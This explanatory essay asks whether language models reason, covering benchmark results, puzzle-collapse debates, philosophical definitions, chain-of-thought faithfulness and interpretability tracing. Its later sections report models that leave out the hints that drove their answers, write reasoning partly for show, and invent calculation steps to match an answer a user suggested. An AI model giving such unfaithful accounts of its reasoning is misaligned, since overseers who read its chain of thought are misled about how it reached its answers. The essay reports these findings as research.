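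A commercial model's high score may partly reflect training on similar games. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI trained Astra on invented games like these, and ARC Prize's own report lists such practice as a way to inflate the score. Practice on the public games alone is unlikely to explain Astra's 99.9% score, because the private games were deliberately made different. If Astra had trained on thousands of other games, its score would still show that it can learn new rules quickly within a familiar type of game, but it would be weaker evidence about how Astra handles kinds of tasks it wasn't prepared for.

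ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. That requirement may be hard to reconcile with the principle behind the earlier versions, that ordinary people should find the tasks easy. A model that fails a puzzle most adults can solve clearly lacks something they have. If most adults fail it too, the result is much weaker evidence about whether the model has their kind of general intelligence.

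## Why models that pass hard exams still fail easy questions

GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, yet leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Such mistakes may mean that the models lack some basic ability, a gap that critics say exam scores don't reveal, or that they have the ability but don't apply it every time. Repeating a question helps to tell which, because a model that lacks the ability should fail on every attempt rather than only on some.

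### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google released a test of elementary questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers started from widely shared social-media posts in which models made silly mistakes, then gathered about 500 trial prompts from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. They used these prompts to identify 23 narrow skills, such as basic arithmetic, obeying a strict instruction and knowing how gravity works, and wrote new exam questions for each skill. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Another asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them (four).

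The researchers ran each candidate question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A question could become a "seed" only if at least one attempt failed and reviewers agreed that the task was easy to explain, that people could do it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would look absurd. Each seed in the final exam belongs to a family of four closely related prompts. The exam has 136 families, or 544 prompts.

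This filter exaggerates how often models fail easy questions, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam exaggerated how often they failed hard ones. Five models made four attempts each, so a question that every model answered correctly 97% of the time would have had a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and passing the filter. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models made significant progress on the test over the previous six months. It also invites the public to submit new everyday questions that current models get wrong, so future versions may stay hard even if models improve.

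Kelly and colleagues score the same attempts in several ways. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ each time. Its expected scores are

$$\text{pass@1} = p, \qquad \text{pass@4} = 1-(1-p)^4, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = p^4$$

Pass@4 requires at least one right answer in four attempts, and pass⁴ requires all four to be right. A model with $p = 0.8$ scores 80% on pass@1, 99.8% on pass@4 and 41% on pass⁴. The strictest measure, family pass⁴, requires the model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers.

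The top five of the 18 models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They all score 100% on family pass@4, which accepts a success on a retry. On the stricter family pass⁴, they average 85.8%, and the best of them scores 92.4%. Weaker models differ from them mainly in consistency. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart together, the lowest score is 98.5% on family pass@4 but 18.6% on family pass⁴.

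### Why the strict score is higher than chance would give

If a model gets 97% of attempts right and its failures strike at random, the chance of 16 right answers in a row is

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

If a model succeeded on 98% of attempts and its failures were random, it would score only 72%. The lowest score among the five top models is 80.5%, so their failures must cluster on particular prompts, and most families must have none.

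You can estimate how strongly the errors cluster. Sixteen attempts at each of 136 families make 2,176 attempts, and 3% of those is about 65 errors. If the errors were spread at random, about 52 families would have at least one. The average family pass⁴ of 85.8% implies that only about 19 do. Those families average three or four errors in 16 attempts, an error rate of about 21%, while the other 117 or so have none.

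The most likely cause of that pattern is some feature of those prompts, such as a crowded image or an instruction that goes against habit, which the model handles on most attempts but not all. A model that couldn't do a task would fail it nearly every time, and pure bad luck would spread the errors around. The lenient score of 100% is slightly weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because guessing can raise it. A model that picked at random between three, four and five mugs would be right at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

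Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts also helps less when errors cluster on particular prompts, as it does on the hard steps of long puzzles. The majority of three attempts will be wrong about 0.3% of the time if a model has a 3% chance of error on every prompt, but 11% of the time on a prompt where the chance of error is 21%.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each setup 30 times on six benchmarks, including the difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Differences between benchmarks, systems and individual questions explained about three-quarters of the variation in results. Luck that affected a whole run explained only about 1%. The remaining quarter was unexplained and would include luck on single questions.

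They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, to zero, so that it always took the likeliest one. Scores still varied about as much from run to run, so random token choice can't be the main source of inconsistency. Part of the reason may be that commercial services seldom guarantee identical calculations on every request. The tests used mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1 Nano, and the leading models of late 2026 may be more consistent.

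### Most of the easy failures are failures of sight

In the Google tests, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. More reasoning effort helped the models far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, probably because a text question puts every fact into tokens that the model can use again at each step. With an image, the network first has to turn the picture into vectors. If it gets the colour of a letter wrong then, a longer chain of thought starts from the wrong colour.

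If the same 73% holds for the top five models, only about 18 of each model's 2,176 attempts failed for any other reason. Only those 18 could be failures of logic, and they come from questions that the researchers chose because models had gotten them wrong.

A second test, from October 2026, showed a much larger gap in vision. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test's 522 questions, which Scale Labs and the startup Elorian wrote about photographs and video clips. Typical questions are whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or who in a room has unspoken authority. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. The median score of the 25 models was 30.9%.

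Scale Labs examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and classed 94% as failures to notice something in the picture and 5% as errors of logic. The 94% depends on how you classify errors, since working out who has authority in a room takes social judgement as well as eyesight. An average of 4,000 reasoning tokens per answer didn't solve the problem and sometimes lowered accuracy. Cropping the images to help the models focus had little effect. Scale Labs concludes that more reasoning can't make up for architectural limits in computer vision. The results support the point about reasoning, but they can't show whether the limits come from the architecture or the training.

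Most of these failures are errors of perception, not logic, like misreading a sign without your glasses. They count against the claim that models can do nearly everything people can, which includes seeing, but they are weak evidence about whether a transformer can reason.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Eyesight can't explain the best-known failures of reasoning models, because the puzzles were in text. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, wanted problems that they could make harder one notch at a time without changing the rules. They also wanted to check every move with software, not only the final answer. They chose four puzzles:

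- **Tower of Hanoi** is the disk puzzle in which a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping** starts with red checkers on the left, blue ones on the right and one gap between them. The two colours have to change sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, and no checker may move backwards.
- **River Crossing** has actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too.
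- **Blocks World** involves rearranging stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with versions of the same models that answered without a long chain of thought, such as V3, and took 25 answers at each level of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

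| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where reasoning models began to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ | 7 or 8 disks, so 127 or 255 moves |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 of each colour, so 24 moves |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |

As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room to write much more. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. When Shojaee and colleagues put a complete method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, performance on Hanoi and Checker Jumping didn't improve. They concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

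### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen was clearly right that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and models had scored zero for not solving those puzzles. The Apple researchers now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but they point out that models mostly failed from three pairs on, where solutions do exist.

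Lawsen also argued that models run out of space to write the moves, or stop because they expect to run out. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But at about ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take roughly 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen estimated that models would reach that limit only at 12 or 13 disks. The estimate in an earlier version of the reply, about seven disks, would have explained the collapse, but it was based on the wrong assumption that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step.

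The Apple researchers answered that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 with eight disks. A model that stops to save space leaves its list of moves unfinished rather than making an illegal move, so early stopping can't explain these errors. In a later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks and never ran out.

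One of Lawsen's tests asked for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, several models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they have learned the method, but it's weak evidence that they can work one out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools in such tests, for the same reason a mathematics teacher might not let students do integrals with software. They also ask how a model that can't follow steps reliably could be trusted with complex code.

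The two sides' results conflict less than their papers' titles do. The models could write the method as a program, but even when the prompt gave them the method, they failed to carry it out over many moves. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also accept that performance drops sharply, but they attribute the drop to an "agentic gap" and say that features of the experiment made it look like a limit on reasoning.

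### What later experiments found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To reduce the effect of output length, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the moves did worse, struggling from four disks on. They rarely broke a rule but often got stuck moving the same disks back and forth.

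Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, in up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can return, over and over, with each pair staying together. This routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but needs no planning. With three seats, pairs have to split up, and few sequences work. The model could easily produce a long solution by repeating one pattern, but had trouble with a short one that required a search. The collapse on River Crossing therefore looks more like a real limit on planning, at least for that model, than the collapse on Hanoi does.

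The Tower of Hanoi results are harder to interpret, because the sharp drop in accuracy comes partly from plotting it against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time, with independent errors, would solve the five-disk puzzle 86% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 28% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle less than 1% of the time. Its accuracy would seem to collapse on the graph, even though it is equally good at every move.

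In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that depended on the puzzle. Doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. They reason that a model with a genuine method should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop is a sign of pattern matching. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, so it also predicts a sharp drop for a model that follows the right method with occasional slips. The lack of carryover between puzzles is better evidence for their view.

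Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more detailed account of how slips arise. At each step of a long sum, a network has to attend to a few digits and ignore many similar ones. It never does this perfectly, and they propose that the small errors add up until a wrong token becomes likelier than the right one. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

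$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. Take $r = 0.00001$. Accuracy is almost 100% at length 100, 92% at 200, 46% at 400 and 14% at 800. Nothing about the model changes between 200 and 400, but anyone who tested only those lengths might think it had stopped reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, arithmetic and reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. The simpler assumption that errors occur independently at each token did not fit. The good fit doesn't prove that noise building up with length causes the errors, since they didn't look inside the networks. Such noise also can't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong sooner with twelve disks than with ten. They found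 some evidence that models switch between methods on tasks like arithmetic, which better explains that result.

The errors also differ from puzzle to puzzle. *LEAD* separates the mistakes OpenAI's o4-mini made in choosing a move from those it made in carrying one out. On Hanoi it mostly chose the wrong move. On Checker Jumping it mostly chose well but wrote down the new position incorrectly, typically by losing count in a long row of checkers of one colour. Every disk in Hanoi has its own number, which makes the position easier to copy, whereas a row of identical letters is the kind of input on which Raju and Netrapalli expect attention to make mistakes. Miscounting such a row is a reasoning error by any strict standard, but it isn't a failure to understand the rules.

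Models have since become a good deal more reliable over long runs, even without the voting that GPT-4.1-mini used to solve the 20-disk puzzle in the experiment by Meyerson and colleagues. In Lee's tests with people who swap rooms, three leading models of late 2026 tracked 1,000 swaps without help from software, about as many steps as the 1,023 moves for ten disks. The story told them every swap, so they only had to carry out the steps, not choose them. But the models of 2025 failed at carrying out the steps of the Hanoi puzzle even when they were given the method.

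### Which kinds of failure persist

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey several years of research on such mistakes. They sort the mistakes by type of reasoning: informal (everyday judgement), formal (logic, mathematics and code) or embodied (dealing with the physical world). They also sort them by type of failure. Fundamental failures come from the models' design or training and appear in many tasks. Application-specific failures belong to a particular area, such as moral judgement. Robustness failures occur when a trivial change, such as altering the names and numbers in an exam question, makes a model fail a task it can otherwise do.

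Much of the research they cite tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its findings need checking against newer results:

| Failure in the survey | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|
| Inferring a rule from a few examples | Mostly gone on grid puzzles, where the best models score above 95% |
| Guessing what someone else believes | Reasoning models solve many standard tests, but small changes to the story still upset them |
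| Sensitivity to the order of options | Small for strong models on the American law school admission test |
| Holding and updating information | Mixed: 1,000 room swaps without error, but chance-level results on the hardest long tasks in StateBench |
| Suppressing a habitual response | Still tripped models in mid-2026, and 52 prompts in Humanity's First Exam test it |
| Judging physical scenes | Persists, with GPT-6 Astra at 53.6% against 93.1% for people |

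Song and colleagues classify trouble with rules as a fundamental failure, along with weak working memory and a habit of sticking to learned responses. They attribute such failures partly to attention, which spreads too thinly in complex tasks, and partly to training on next-token prediction. The progress on grid puzzles suggests that at least one of these failures isn't fundamental. That progress more likely came from more reasoning and better training than from a change of design, though developers don't disclose enough about their models to rule that out.

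Tests with clear answers also miss failures to understand what the user wants. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it just as hard to work out what the user wants. This is one writer's impression, though he reports that most of the feedback on the model was negative. A question about a neon sign can't reveal this weakness, because what the questioner wants is clear.

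### How the mistakes compare with human slips

People also get easy questions wrong, and they too tend to go wrong on particular questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 70 people short everyday problems, such as "Ali is facing Chicago. Ali turns right" followed by a question about where Chicago is now (to his left). Each person later retried the problems they had got wrong. If the errors had been momentary lapses, most people would have corrected them, but their first and second answers were moderately consistent, to a degree that varied with the type of problem.

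Some of the models' errors closely resemble human ones. Song and colleagues list anchoring, where an early number pulls later estimates towards it, and framing, where rewording the same facts changes the answer. Models probably learned these habits partly from human writing. Most people would also make a mistake if they wrote out 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi in one sitting.

Models differ from people in other ways. Written instructions usually help a person who knows the rules but can't find the method, yet they didn't help the models in the Apple tests. More time helps a person who has misjudged the gap between two cars, because she can look again, while longer reasoning did little to improve the models' visual perception. Human abilities also come in a fairly predictable order. Anyone who can prove an olympiad theorem can almost certainly name the colour of a letter on a sign, but a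 model's success on the theorem is much weaker evidence that it can do the same.

Copies of a model are also more likely than people to make the same mistakes. If thirty people count the same mugs, their mistakes will differ, and they can usually settle the number by comparing their counts. Thirty copies of one model share the same parameters, so several will often get the same prompt wrong. An office that uses a second copy of a model to check the first therefore loses much of the benefit of a second checker.

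## Whether the steps behind a right answer count as reasoning

Two people can agree about language models' exam scores and counting mistakes and still disagree about whether the models reason, because they mean different things by the word. One may think a system reasons if it reliably reaches valid conclusions, while the other also considers how it reaches them.

### Definitions by achievement and by process

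On the achievement definition, a system reasons if it draws conclusions that follow from the premises and keeps doing so when the premises are varied and new. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines reasoning as the ability to break down a complex problem, apply logical rules and arrive at a correct conclusion, even if the ability comes from training a large network. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues on similar grounds that language models are the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains. One of its examples is an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others, a situation models probably haven't read much about.

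Process definitions add a condition on how the system gets from premises to conclusion. The philosophers Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, compare three of them:

- For Paul Boghossian, you infer a conclusion only if you take the premises to support it. If you are wrong about that, you have still reasoned, but badly.
- For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, your mind must have a rule built into it that moves you to the conclusion because of the form of the premises. You can have the rule and still break it often, as long as it would describe every such step if you never slipped.
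- For Cameron Buckner, it is enough to judge that a case resembles earlier ones. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them, and a lioness who recognises that situation and attacks is making an inference.

Some philosophers also think reasoning requires understanding what the symbols mean. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, whom Gottlieb and colleagues criticise, argue that if a language model had beliefs, they would be about patterns of words, not the world. Logic can be checked without this understanding, as when the program Lean checks a proof about prime numbers.

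### One syllogism, three machines

Take an invented syllogism: all cellists are musicians, Vera is a cellist, so Vera is a musician. Three very different machines could give that answer. A lookup table stores it next to the premises. A pattern matcher gives the word that usually goes with the words in the question. A rule follower applies the rule that if all F are G, and x is F, then x is G, whatever F, G and x stand for. Their answers differ when the premises change:

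| Premises | Lookup table | Pattern matcher | Rule follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cellists are musicians. Vera is a cellist. | Vera is a musician | Vera is a musician | Vera is a musician |
| All cellists are plumbers. Vera is a cellist. | No entry | Vera is a musician | Vera is a plumber |
| All cellists are musicians. Vera is a musician. | No entry | Vera is a cellist | Can't tell if she is a cellist |

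An exam with only the top row wouldn't distinguish the machines, but with enough new cases even the achievement definition excludes the lookup table and the pattern matcher. Nobody could build the all-purpose table of stored answers that the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines, because it would need too many entries. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 names, the Vera syllogism has 100 billion versions. A chain of 20 "all" premises (all cellists are plumbers, all plumbers are Danes, and so on) has about $10^{87}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So a system that gets long chains of arbitrary nouns right isn't looking up the answers.

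Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a way to measure how close a model comes to following a rule. Write $\kappa(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to continuation $y$ after text $x$. A model that follows a rule should give nearly the same probabilities after a change $t$ that leaves the logic alone, and should give a high probability to whatever the rule implies:

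$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1-\delta$$

$V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability that the conclusion about Vera follows, and 90% after plumbers replace musicians. Then $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.08 and $\delta$ at least 0.10. Both would be zero for a perfect rule follower.

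Højer doesn't think good results would establish reasoning. Training only rewards matching the data and doesn't enforce logic, so on this view low values show only that a model is stable. But people don't score zero either. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic, and both tended to call believable conclusions valid.

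### Does the training objective tell us what a model computes?

Like Højer's objection, Vannacci's reply to Chen and colleagues is about how models come to be. Chen and colleagues judge people and models alike by their outputs. Vannacci calls that symmetry "fictitious" because human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and nobody fully understands what generates it, while engineers build language models and know their operating principle. Vannacci therefore considers token prediction a sufficient explanation for a model but not for a person.

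This argument assumes that the training objective determines what the trained network does, but Li and Webb (2026) showed in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that it doesn't, at least in small networks. They trained transformers to complete patterns such as "lamp river river, stone cloud", where the right completion is "cloud" because the third word of the example repeats the second. If the example were "lamp river lamp", the right completion would be "stone". In some training runs, any word could fill either role in the pattern. In others, half of the words only ever appeared in the first role and half only in the second, so a network could learn which words belong to which role without comparing them.

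Networks trained on unbiased data and networks trained on fully biased data both got nearly everything right on familiar data. Li and Webb then replaced the networks' internal signal for one role with the signal for the other. In networks trained on unbiased data, this switched the answer 98% of the time to the one the opposite rule gives. In networks trained on fully biased data, it almost never did. The difference affected behaviour only when the researchers reversed the words' roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words then failed if their training data had been biased and did well if it hadn't, but networks with larger vocabularies handled the reversal even after biased training. Multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, gave much the same results, so the variety of the data mattered more than the network's design.

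The computation can also change while the training objective stays the same. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that language models tended to guess randomly whether Socrates is mortal when the prompt also contained distracting premises. A three-layer transformer they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

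Vannacci accepts that a model's internal complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output, but a process definition of reasoning depends on those steps. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the argument that a system can't have some mental capacity because all it does is predict tokens or multiply matrices. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that developers train models to predict tokens, but argues that prediction is an incomplete account of what the models do. Likewise, knowing that natural selection shaped the human brain doesn't tell us how people solve syllogisms.

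Vannacci is partly right. Knowing how a model was trained is a good reason to suspect shortcuts, because the data may contain some that a person would never have the chance to learn. But another difference between people and models helps the other side: researchers can stop a model, change one number inside it and run it again, which they can't do with a person.

Gottlieb and colleagues try to settle the question from outside the model, using the difference between associations and inferences. Reasons can change an inference, but only conditioning can break an association. If poisoned lutefisk makes you sick, for example, the smell will still nauseate you after you learn about the poison, until conditioning, such as repeated exposure without sickness, breaks the link. They argue that further pretraining weakens a model's links as repeated exposure does, that training on human ratings works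 like reward and punishment, and that chatting with a model doesn't amount to giving it reasons. They conclude that if models think at all, they probably think only by association.

The claim about chatting is the weakest part. If you tell a model that all cellists are plumbers and it changes its conclusion about Vera, that looks a lot like responding to a reason, though Gottlieb and colleagues would not classify it that way. Li and Webb's results also count against the argument from training. The same kind of training produced some networks that used a rule and others that used a shortcut, so knowing that training changes a model doesn't show whether it uses a rule or a shortcut.

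### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. Researchers usually detect unfaithful text through inconsistencies, such as when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments.

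In the best-known test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Then they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier experiment of the same kind found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

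These percentages depend on the classification method. In Young's earlier comparison, three methods applied to the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also shows only that the text left out a cause when a model follows a hint without mentioning it. The steps the text does include may still have contributed to the answer.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested directly whether the written steps contribute to the answer. They took chains of thought that had led Google's Gemma-2-9B to the right answer, changed one step, for example by turning a 2 into a 7, then cut off the text there and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the text, the mistake should carry through to it.

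| Test set | Model's normal accuracy | Planted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its written steps affected its answer. The type of error explains little of this, since altered numbers in those steps caused a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K.

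A model that recovers from an error planted in its written steps may have ignored those steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to judge which had happened, and the share of recoveries it classed as ignoring the steps ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. Human annotators agreed most with the judgments made under the instructions that gave the higher figure, so on easy questions the written steps probably contribute little to the answer.

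Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Reasoning Theater* by examining the network's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B from that activity while the model was still writing. For comparison, they used a second language model as a monitor, to detect from the text so far whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU questions, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together.

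This pattern was clear for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster one method improved than the other. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for R1, compared with 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, so part of GPT-OSS's text seems to have been for show even on hard questions. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

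A model that knows an answer before explaining it may still be able to reason. Many MMLU questions can be answered from memory, as a historian can recall the year of Waterloo before writing a paragraph about it. The evidence that the written steps help produce the answer comes from harder questions, and it agrees with the experiments in which erasing a model's chain of thought cut its accuracy on competition mathematics by more than half.

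### The case against reading the text as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling the text a model produces before its answer "reasoning". They accept that this text improves accuracy, but ask whether it leads to the answer in any logical sense, not whether it resembles human thought.

Ordinary chains of thought are hard to check, so researchers trained transformers on mazes, where software can check every step. Each training example included a maze, the record of a standard search method working through it, and the path that the method found. The trained models' records and paths were only loosely related: a valid record did not guarantee a correct path, nor did a correct path guarantee a valid record. The researchers then trained models on records swapped between mazes, so that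 each record described the wrong maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, and dipped only when the two were mixed. The researchers suggest that models benefit from a consistent pattern in their training data, not from the meaning of the steps.

The length of the text can mislead too. A model that Kambhampati and colleagues trained on complicated mazes failed on an open grid with no walls, and often wrote until it ran out of space. They are also sceptical of DeepSeek-R1's "aha" moments, in which the model writes that it has had a sudden insight. They argue that the only change between one pass through the network and the next is one more token. However, Boppana and colleagues found that such moments occurred almost only in answers during which the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though they couldn't consistently show that the words and the shift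 came at the same time.

The maze results are strong evidence that a model can benefit from text that makes no sense as an argument, but weaker evidence about hard problems. A swapped record contains nothing about the maze being solved, so the network must have found the path without it. The network can't do that when it has to follow 1,000 room swaps, because it then needs somewhere to store the current state. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. It also cites the view that a chain is best understood as a place to store the computation rather than as a message to a reader.

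Such a store doesn't have to be readable. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought, and its accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained it to write clear English. Readable chains can also mislead. In one experiment, people who couldn't check the solutions themselves were more likely to accept wrong answers when they were shown the chain of thought. A convincing chain of thought is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model reasoned well, and the same caution applies to the shorthand notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing ARC-AGI-3.

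### Tracing inference inside the network

Researchers can also look for the steps in the network itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of millions of "features", units that each respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. They traced which features activated which, then checked the result by changing those features in the real model.

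Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have memorised. They found that the features for Dallas activated the features for Texas, which combined with the features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the two-step route and a shortcut at once.

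Other researchers have found the same steps in open models. *MicroLens* (2026) used a similar swap to make Google's Gemma-3-4B answer "Sacramento", and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced the steps to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that in problems with more than two steps, later results can appear in earlier layers than the steps they depend on. It describes the process as probabilistic recall, not step-by-step logic.

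The clearest sign of a general method comes from arithmetic. When the model added 36 and 59, one of its features responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, although the citation didn't mention addition. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

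The same model can also work backwards from a suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it had got by dividing 4 by 5. When they suggested a different answer, its written steps led to that one instead. When the problem needed the square root of 64, it calculated 8 whatever they suggested. So the model wrote down the calculation it had done when it could do the sum, and invented one when it couldn't.

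Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found a mechanism for syllogisms that works whatever the nouns are. If all cellists are musicians and all musicians are Danes, the mechanism suppresses "musicians", the term that links the premises, so that the model can conclude that all cellists are Danes. Other parts of the network, which carry common-sense knowledge, interfere with this mechanism, which would help explain why models favour believable conclusions. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) traced the circuits that two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, use to chain several logical steps despite distracting clauses, without writing out any of them.

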